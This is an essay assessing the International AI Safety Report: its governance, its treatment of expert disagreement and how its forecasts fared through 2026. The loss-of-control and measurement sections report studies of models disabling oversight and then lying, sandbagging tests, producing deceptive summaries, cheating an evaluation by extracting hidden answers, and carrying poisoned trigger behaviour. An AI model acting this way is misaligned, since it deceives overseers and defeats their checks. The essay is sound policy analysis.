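# The International AI Safety Report as a Test of Expert-Panel Synthesis for AI Policy

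## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who decides what it says?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and methods for managing those risks. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023 and still provides much of its staff. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. A writing group drafts the text. Senior advisers, most of them academics, review it, as does an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by some 30 governments and a few international organisations.

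In *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as an inspiration for the AI report's principles. However, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, while no government has to approve any part of the AI report, and Bengio has the final say on its text.

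### From Bletchley to the 2026 report

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which both the United States and China attended. On the summit's second day, the UK government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that the countries present would support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio was to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed. His task did not include producing new research or recommending policy or regulation.

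Ministers explained the purpose to the UK Parliament by saying that those attending had agreed that decisions on AI safety must rest on appropriate evidence if the public was to trust them. Bengio said more bluntly, in an interview with Hemmadi (2023) for *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, that governments cannot regulate something they have not mastered.

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. It gives the number of contributing experts as 75. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It gives the total as 96, while the UK government's web page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives 100. The printed list of contributors adds up to 96: the Chair,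 33 panel members, 32 senior advisers, 28 writers, a scientific lead and a lead writer. The government did not explain its figure, which is probably 96 rounded up.

*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Bengio's own research institute, Mila, contains a more important mistake. It describes all 96 experts as nominees of governments and international organisations, but only the 33 panel members were. Nearly two thirds of the contributors, including everyone who drafted the text, were chosen another way.

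After two short Key Updates in late 2025, the second full report came out in February 2026, with over 100 contributors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report had covered.

### How a draft becomes the final text

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures. They formally covered the interim and 2025 reports, with a review due before any later edition. The process that Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe for the 2026 report follows the same pattern.

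Each nation at the Bletchley summit first nominates one person to the panel, as does the UN. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined for the 2025 report. The Chair has no say over these nominations but appoints the writing group and the senior advisers, who are supposed to come from a range of backgrounds and whose names are public.

The secretariat links the Chair with everyone else involved. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body, hosted it for the interim report, when it had one member from Mila. By 2026, its listed members included nine people from the institute and five from Mila. The secretariat manages the recruitment of writers, assembles the panel, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the Chair on which writers to choose and how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

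The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being written. The Chair presides, and the panel comments on drafts at these meetings. In the 2026 round, outside specialists read early versions of the chapters, then the panel and the senior advisers saw a consolidated draft. The writers then considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

If the panel disagrees, the Chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and the Chair decides if they cannot find one. The panel then sees a near-final version. A member who still objects may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did in the interim report, but the main text does not change. The panel does not vote, and no ministry signs off on the report.

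The Chair has final authority over the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. Both full reports also state that the independent experts writing them had full discretion over the content. The two descriptions are compatible as long as the team agrees; when it does not, the Chair decides under the procedures.

The Chair may not recommend policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues could record, for example, that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but they could not advise governments to make such frameworks compulsory. The rule still leaves plenty of room for judgement, since someone has to choose which risks get a chapter and how confident each sentence should sound.

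That is a lot of discretion for one person, and Bengio came to the job with views of his own. Hemmadi reported that by November 2023 Bengio had signed open letters calling for a pause in developing more powerful models and for more attention to the risk of human extinction. The report's balance depends heavily on whom the Chair appoints and how the Chair handles objections, because the procedures contain no outside check on either, though Bengio's views don't show that the text is slanted.

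Sources disagree about who made these rules. According to the UK government's page for the 2025 report, the Chair and the panel agreed them. But *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) says the UK set them unilaterally and gave the Chair full editorial control. The paper is unlikely to be hostile to the report, since one of its co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng, belonged to the report's writing group. The government announced the panel and published the procedures on the same day, which fits the paper's account better, though the panel may have seen a draft beforehand.

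### Who the governments nominated

The 2025 report has the most convenient list to work through, because it gives an affiliation for each of the 33 panel members. Sorted by those affiliations, the panel looks like this:

| Where the nominee worked | Number | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Government, public agency or international organisation | 18 | Canada, EU, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, OECD, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, UN, US |
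| University or research institute | 8 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Republic of Korea, Spain |
| Company | 3 | Japan (Sony), Mexico (LobsterTel), Philippines (CirroLytix) |
| Advisory body or innovation centre, hard to place | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |

Officials therefore made up more than half of the panel, and close to two thirds with the four doubtful cases included. The distinction between officials and other members is not always clear. Andrea Monti, Italy's nominee, is listed under a university in the interim report and under the office of an Italian undersecretary of state eight months later. Some of the officials are scientists by role, including Canada's chief science advisor and the chief scientific adviser of the UK's technology department.

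Governments choose their nominees and usually also pay the salaries of the 18 who are officials, so it would be odd to call those officials independent of them. Governments can also replace their nominees. The US nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department in January 2025, but by July it was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel there, according to the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*. No US nominee appears in the 2026 report. According to the same list, panel members promote the findings in their own countries, which is closer to representing a government than to judging the report impartially. The Australian government calls its nominee, a research director at the national science agency, "Australia's representative" in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

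But nomination does not make a member's comments an official position or give the nominating government power over the text. We also can't infer much from it about the eight academics, who may have been free to say whatever they liked. The claim to independence has to rest on the writers. None of those listed in 2025 or 2026 gave a government ministry or a developer of leading AI models as an employer. In his forewords to the interim and 2025 reports, Bengio thanks the UK government for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence".

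Governments don't control the report's content, but they have some influence over it, because a panel with 18 officials comments on the drafts and a government institute coordinates the edits. The government's own page goes too far when it rules out any "industry or government influence over the content".

In the 2026 report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that the panel "provided technical feedback only", a statement missing from the 2025 contributor page. They added that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. This wording had already appeared in the *Second Key Update* in November 2025 (Bengio, 2025). It does not change the panel's powers, which were always advisory. It is probably meant to protect the nominees, since an official can now correct a chapter on safeguards without seeming to commit a ministry to regulating them. It also makes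 it easier for a government to say that its nominee's participation did not commit it to anything.

### Companies as reviewers

The process has changed most in how it takes outside input. For the interim report, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and consulted very few civil society organisations. The panel still included people from companies, nominated by Japan, Mexico and the Philippines, but no AI developer reviewed the draft as a company.

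In a note at the end of that report, Bengio said this would not last. Companies had driven most of the recent advances and were publishing risk research that the report cited, so they would be invited to submit evidence for the next edition. Pouget and colleagues identified a related weakness, which is that a review relying on published sources cannot include the proprietary data that makes up much of the most current evidence on advanced AI.

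Fourteen companies and 19 civil society organisations reviewed the 2025 report. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed the 2026 report, but Zhipu is not listed among them.

The writers must consider reviewers' comments but need not accept them, and only panel members have the right to have a differing view published. The lists give the reviewers' names but not their comments, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic or Meta got a sentence changed. Publishing the comments would be an easy improvement, since these firms have a direct interest in how the report describes their products.

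### The IPCC's way of doing it

The IPCC has three levels of government endorsement (IPCC, 2024). Full reports need "acceptance", which means governments agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. Synthesis reports need "adoption", which proceeds section by section. Only the summaries for policymakers, the part most politicians will read, need "approval", which means delegates go through every line with the scientists present until the participating countries agree.

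*Governmental Approval* describes how governments approve an IPCC report, based on De Pryck's observation of the plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022. Governments first approve the report's outline and comment on a draft. In the approval session, which usually lasts a week, the authors sit on a podium and answer requests for changes. A disputed sentence goes to an informal huddle or to a contact group chaired jointly by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If no compromise emerges, the dissent can go into a footnote or the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the passage. The AI report differs most from the IPCC's process at this point, because the Chair's wording stands after a deadlock.

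Accounts differ on how far the IPCC's scientists can resist governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says they can veto any change that does not reflect the science. De Pryck writes that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, but that authors come under strong pressure to compromise. One author, the philosopher John Broome, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and gave way only after authors threatened to resign. In the same assessment round, a graph of emissions by countries' income group caused conflict because it touched on the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the summaries clearer.

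Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that a similar structure for AI would face similar pressure, as well as pressure from developers' commercial interests. Bengio had the same worry from the start, telling Hemmadi that lobbying like that reported at the IPCC might also affect the AI report, but that the tight timeline could limit it.

The timeline is tight. Pouget and colleagues estimate that an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Bengio's team delivered the interim report about six months after the commission, and both full reports within 27 months of it. Writing on the 2025 report stopped on 5 December 2024, less than eight weeks before publication. Thirty governments probably could not have negotiated a summary in that time, let alone one that was still current when they finished.

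The IPCC's slow process secures commitment from governments. Once they have approved a summary, they are generally expected not to dispute its statements in other international forums, including climate negotiations. De Pryck considers this one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing among policymakers. But the commitment can be weak. After approving the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings.

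The AI report requires no such commitment from governments. The nearest equivalent is a foreword by a minister. British and South Korean ministers each wrote one for the interim report, British and French ministers wrote a joint one in 2025, and British and Indian ministers each wrote one in 2026. Each time, the non-British minister came from the country hosting the next summit. A government risks little by providing a foreword, since it does not oblige the minister to accept anything in the report.

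Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be fast, independent and politically binding at once. They proposed a slower UN report, which member states would help write, and a yearly report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel, with Bengio as one of its two co-chairs.

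## How does the report handle disagreement about timelines and risks?

Two of the most disputed questions in the report are how fast AI will progress and whether people could lose control of it. As Chair, Bengio has the final say over the text and could favour one side, but he and the writers have mostly set out the competing positions and explained why experts hold them, without choosing between them. Readers learn a good deal about the arguments, but not how many experts are on each side or how probable each outcome is. The 2026 report adds some probabilities, but only for a few narrow questions.

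### The pace of progress

The summary of Bengio's interim report contrasts experts who think a slowdown is "by far most likely" with others who think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". These views can overlap, since someone can expect a slowdown and still think very fast progress possible. The main text says that different experts think progress could happen "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", a wording that outlasted the summary's.

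Bengio's 2025 report repeats those words and adds that the available evidence, as well as expert opinion, supports each of the three speeds. This is a stronger claim, because it means a neutral reader of the research could not rule any of them out either. But the section's list of definitions doesn't include any of the three speeds, so it is hard to imagine a rate of progress, short of a complete halt, that would have contradicted the claim.

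In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a plateau to the range of possible paths and wrote that there was "little expert consensus" on which was most likely. That conclusion had barely changed in 21 months, but their explanation of why experts disagree had changed more.

In the first two editions, the dispute is mainly about scaling, or training models with more computing power and data. According to the interim report, some researchers think that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate conceptual advances, could produce AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Sceptics answer that systems built with deep learning, the current approach, lack causal reasoning, common sense and flexible models of the world, and that scaling alone won't supply them. If the sceptics are right, progress depends on breakthroughs, which are rare and could take many years.

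The 2025 report has new evidence for both sides. Early language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, and scaling overcame that. But some of the models' high test scores probably reflected memorised patterns. The report also describes a second kind of scaling, in which a trained model uses more computation on each problem. This might sustain progress even if larger training runs bring smaller gains.

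By 2026, the question of whether AI would speed up AI research had become more prominent. If it does, each advance could bring the next one sooner. Bengio and colleagues had mixed evidence. AI agents did better than people on two-hour research engineering tasks but worse on eight-hour ones, and such tests leave out the vague goals and slow experiments of real research.

Experts disagree less about inputs such as computing power than about what those inputs will achieve. According to the 2025 report, it is likely feasible for the largest training runs of 2030 to use 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2023. The 2026 report is harder to use because it gives two different figures for growth by 2030. A list of key points gives 125-fold, while the main text of the same section gives roughly 3,000-fold if the recent trend of about fivefold growth a year continues. Three years of fivefold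 growth would produce the first figure and five years the second, but the report does not explain the difference.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. All three editions state that the AI systems of their time lacked the capabilities to cause this. Experts disagree about future systems. According to Bengio's interim report, some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as a low-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe.

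The 2025 report keeps the three camps but now describes the third as seeing a "modest-likelihood" risk. The report does not explain the change, so readers cannot tell whether those experts became more worried or an editor just changed the wording.

In their 2026 passage on expert disagreement, Bengio and colleagues contrasted only two groups, experts who find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and experts who do not. They themselves concluded that loss of control has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is close to the third camp's view in the earlier editions. They also concentrated on particularly severe scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine human control, so the camps in different editions are not answering exactly the same question.

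The interim report gives each side's reasons, which are more informative than the labels. On one side, AI systems can satisfy an objective in ways their developers did not intend. Language models, for example, adjust their stated views to match a user's because this gets better feedback, and more capable systems can find more such shortcuts. Economic pressure may also lead people to hand over important decisions. In mathematical models, many sufficiently capable agents would resist interference, since an agent that is switched off cannot achieve its goal. On the other side, the agent's goal is chosen at random in most of these models, whereas developers can influence which goals a real system acquires. Some newer and more capable systems had also proved easier to control because of better training and oversight.

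Bengio's 2025 report separates whether future AI will be able to undermine control from whether it would do so. On the first question, nobody can rule out such capabilities within the next several years if progress is extremely rapid, but otherwise they are unlikely to arrive in that time. This is probably the most useful point on the subject in any of the editions, because it shows that much of the disagreement about near-term loss of control is about timelines.

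For the second part, the report cites experiments. In one, people under time pressure gave feedback on an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, often with fake quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place at first, so the system learned to go to that place and still went there after the researchers moved the coin. The report also includes reassuring findings. Human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive outputs, and a wider range of training examples usually reduces mistakes like the one with the coin. There was little evidence that such mistakes were a major problem in general-purpose AI.

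The 2026 report adds a third factor, how much access and permission people give an AI system. It also has more laboratory evidence. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. However, the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught, and nobody had seen them combine the necessary capabilities over long periods in the real world. The sceptics Bengio and colleagues cite argue that AI will never develop those capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

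The interim report's summary attributes disagreements about risk to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those efforts will work, and how quickly AI will advance. The first two matter for policymakers because an expert who calls loss of control implausible may be assuming that governments and companies will prevent it. A government that did nothing because of that expert's view would undermine the assumption behind it.

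### Probabilities and the IPCC scale

The phrase "some experts" gives no indication of how many experts hold a view. The closest thing to a headcount in the earlier discussions of loss of control is a statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures do not show how many researchers disagree. The interim report notes that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control, but the 2025 report drops this caveat and lists loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign.

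The IPCC's authors have a fixed vocabulary for probability, set out in guidance from 2010. Its main terms are:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. They normally use the likelihood terms only when their confidence is high.

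The change from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" shows why a scale like the IPCC's would help with AI. If the IPCC moved an outcome from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", readers would know that the top of the range had risen from 10% to 33%. Governments need to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is, since a 1% chance and a 30% chance justify very different amounts of spending. Numbers would also let people check afterwards how accurate the experts' judgements were.

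The main argument against a scale is that little evidence would support the numbers. Climate scientists have physical models and long records of measurements, but Bengio's interim report notes that there is no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control, and that expert opinion cannot replace the missing research. A single term could also hide disagreement. If half the experts put a risk at 1% and the other half at 60%, the average is about 30%, or "unlikely", which describes neither group's view. The risk also depends on how governments respond to it, but the IPCC handles a similar problem with future emissions by giving separate projections for different emissions paths.

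These objections are stronger against a single consensus probability than against numbers in general. Bengio's team could ask contributors for their own estimates and publish the full distribution, which would also show how many contributors hold each view. The IPCC's confidence ratings would be even easier to adopt. Under its rules, loss of control would probably get a low confidence rating and no likelihood term.

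### Scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 report

Bengio and colleagues made the range of possible progress more concrete with four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed:

- If progress stalls, AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs detailed instructions and checking.
- If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own errors, but it cannot reliably learn new skills.
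- If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, with people providing high-level direction.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and works towards broad goals by itself, though it still mostly lags behind them in physical work.

Each scenario has a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft, for example, climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while DNA sequencing improved faster and faster between 2000 and 2020.

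These descriptions are a clear improvement on "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", because in 2030 people will be able to judge which came closest. But the report calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities, even though one is close to a simple extrapolation. In late 2025, AI agents could complete well-specified software tasks that take people half an hour, with an 80% success rate, and this length had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, it would reach about 64 hours at the start of 2030 and 190 hours, more than a working month, by the end of the year. The third scenario is therefore roughly what would happen if the trend held and spread from software to other professions, and the experts disagree about whether it will do either.

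The 2026 report also draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI research would speed up in the next few years, making as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction.

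The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two and a half, but both groups thought the speed-up unlikely and neither dismissed it. Knowing this is much more useful to a government than hearing that some experts expect acceleration and others don't. The forecasters also considered a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, and in that case the estimate rose to 18%. Bengio and colleagues do not say whose estimate this was, but it must be the superforecasters', since the experts' estimate was already higher than 18%. The rise suggests that the superforecasters were sceptical partly because they doubted AI would become that good at research.

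Another forecast gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Forecasts like this can be checked against results, which is a good reason to publish more of them. For the research speed-up, however, the writers give medians but not the number of forecasters or the spread of their answers, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts clustered around 20% or split into two camps.

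### The only recorded dissenter

Of the 32 panel members who advised on the interim report, only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, recorded a differing view. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, along with the regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments before AI systems are built and deployed a significant omission.

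Neither objection disputes a statement about timelines or the likelihood of loss of control. The later editions have no section for differing views, and the footnotes to the 2025 report's sections on the pace of progress and loss of control contain no dissents.

The small number of dissents is therefore weak evidence of agreement. In both the interim and 2025 reports, the contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The senior advisers in 2025 and 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a normal technology that will take decades to transform society. Neither sat on the panel, so neither could have a dissent published, and a report that lists every camp's views would have given them little to object to. Some nominees may have got the changes they wanted in the drafts,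 and officials may be reluctant to object in public.

The lack of dissents suggests that few nominees found the text unacceptable, which has some significance because the 2025 panel included both China and the United States.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide before the experts agree. The interim report ends by appealing to the precautionary principle, the idea that serious but uncertain risks can justify early action. It uses the principle only to call for consensus-building and more resources to understand and address the risks.

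In the 2025 report, Bengio describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make it too late to act. Risks can also appear suddenly, as when cheating with AI at schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma but gave more weight to the risks of acting early, warning that early measures could be harmful or that ineffective ones could become entrenched.

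The 2025 report describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. One is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when specific evidence of a risk appears. The other is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. This requirement shifts the burden of producing evidence to developers, who know far more about their models than governments do.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which criticizes the demand for a high standard of evidence before governments regulate. They are not hostile to the report itself, since Casper belonged to the writing group for all three editions. They argue that requiring such evidence leads to the systematic neglect of some risks, and that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used similar demands to delay regulation. They think AI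 regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. If they are right, the dilemma is partly false, because governments can act early in ways that produce the evidence they are waiting for.

The 2025 report offers a partial reply when it says that policymakers must take into account the costs of preparing for a risk that may never materialise. Rules designed to produce evidence can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in use, so a law that made today's tests compulsory could entrench poor ones. This argument is weaker against making companies disclose the results of tests they already run, a requirement that is easy to meet and to reverse. The dilemma is much harder to escape for expensive measures, such as limits on developing or deploying AI.

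## How well have its statements held up?

The report's forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI can do, while its projection of computing power now looks too high. Its warnings about unreliable tests and the gap between test scores and real work have mostly held up better. Nobody can check its broadest statement about the future, that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

### Out of date before publication

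Between the end of writing on 5 December 2024 and publication in January 2025, OpenAI released early test results for a new model called o3, so Bengio, the Chair, added a note to the front of the 2025 report. He wrote that o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that on some of them it beat many but not all human experts. One result, on abstract reasoning, was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments.

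The note did not retract anything. The main text had already raised the possibility that using more computation on each problem would sustain progress, and o3 was good evidence that this worked. But the report's description of current capabilities was less than eight weeks old when the Chair had to correct it.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up with the field. Key Updates, short supplements between full editions, were meant to fix this. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and what they meant for several risks. It reported that the best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from over 100 subjects, compared with less than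 5% for models from early 2024. It also described laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the evaluators.

The second update, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed on 25 November and dealt with safeguards. It reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. It also reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden behaviour that specific prompts would trigger.

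Both updates came out less than four months before the next full report, too late to help readers in the first nine months of 2025. No third update seems to have supplemented the February 2026 report, although several of its statements went out of date that year. The Australian Government's *First key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still gives the total number of updates as two.

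### Five statements to check

Five statements are specific enough to compare with events up to December 2026:

| Statement | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 50% chance that AI reaches 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | Forecasters cited in the 2026 report | Far too slow |
| AI completes software tasks that take people hours by 2027–2028, and days by 2030, if the trend continues | The 2026 report, extending a published trend | Probably too slow |
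| The largest training runs use about 100 times the 2023 maximum by the end of 2026, if trends continue | The 2025 report | Unconfirmed, probably too high |
| There is a 20% or an 8% chance that AI research speeds up threefold in the next few years | Forecasters cited in the 2026 report | Open |
| Current AI lacks the capabilities to cause loss of control | The 2025 report, describing a consensus | True when written |

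The writers neither made nor endorsed the two sets of forecasts. But they chose which forecasts to print, and a minister reading the report would probably see little difference between printing a forecast and endorsing it.

### Mathematics

The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished math problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The 2026 report doesn't specify which tiers its "undergraduate-level" forecast covers, but the description fits the lower end of Tiers 1 to 3.

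OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, rounded from 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The model has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers as well, more than three years before the date by which the experts gave a 50% chance of this happening. Their estimates were very likely centred on much too late a date, since a model solved nearly all of the harder tier's private problems within a year of publication. An early result alone would not refute a 50% forecast, because the experts must have thought some early dates possible.

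Part of the change came from revisions to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and five removals among the 300 problems in those tiers. If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the old version. The forecasters' 75% may therefore have been impossible on the version in use when they made their forecast.

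Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, but the old ones were already close to the first threshold. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. That works out at about 50% overall. The gap was not statistically significant, though it looks suspicious because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen.

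The 2026 report adds that experts disagreed about whether such gains would carry over to fields beyond mathematics and programming. Telling policymakers about this disagreement still looks right. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in those two fields, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to answer correctly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

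The first Key Update's caution about mathematics, though, has held up poorly. It warned that benchmarks use problems with clear answers and established methods, unlike much real mathematical reasoning. But by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems.

### The length of software tasks

In late 2025, AI agents could complete half-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. Bengio and colleagues projected that if the trend continued, the length of tasks they could complete at that rate would reach hours by 2027–2028 and days by the end of the decade. They warned that many professions need more than 80% reliability, and that the test tasks leave out common difficulties such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

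The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. During 2026 its 80% figure for the best model reached 1 hour and 10 minutes, more than twice the starting point. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, half an hour in late 2025 would become five hours in late 2026 and 50 hours, more than a working week, in late 2027. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so the 50-hour figure may be too high, but the report's dates are probably still too late.

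It is hard to say by how much, because METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success.

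Cheating also complicates measurement. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the task length the model could handle depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

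The 2026 report had already said in February that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This was one of its most useful statements, and it has held up better than any of the numbers.

### Training compute

In the 2025 report, Bengio wrote that if recent trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. He put the trend at about fourfold growth a year, which comes to 64-fold over three years, so 100 was a high estimate even on his own figures.

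Outside estimates put the largest models of 2023 at roughly 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a hundredfold increase would mean 2 to 5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's data, which the 2026 report reproduces, show only that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by 2025. The deadline is a few weeks away, and no public figure confirms a run of the projected size.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Kaplan's figure makes the projection look doubtful but cannot refute it, since Bengio wrote about "some" models and another company may have trained a much larger one. It also shows that a company could reach the frontier with at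 most about five times the compute of the largest 2023 models.

The projection was conditional, so it was not strictly wrong if the trend broke. But it would have misled a policymaker who used it to judge how capable AI would be. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and the 2026 report probably understates how much these could improve. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, and says that at the upper end of this range, models could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a sixfold improvement every year for four years would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute would then miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

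### AI speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best evidence on the 20% and 8% forecasts of progress three times as fast as in 2018–2024. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

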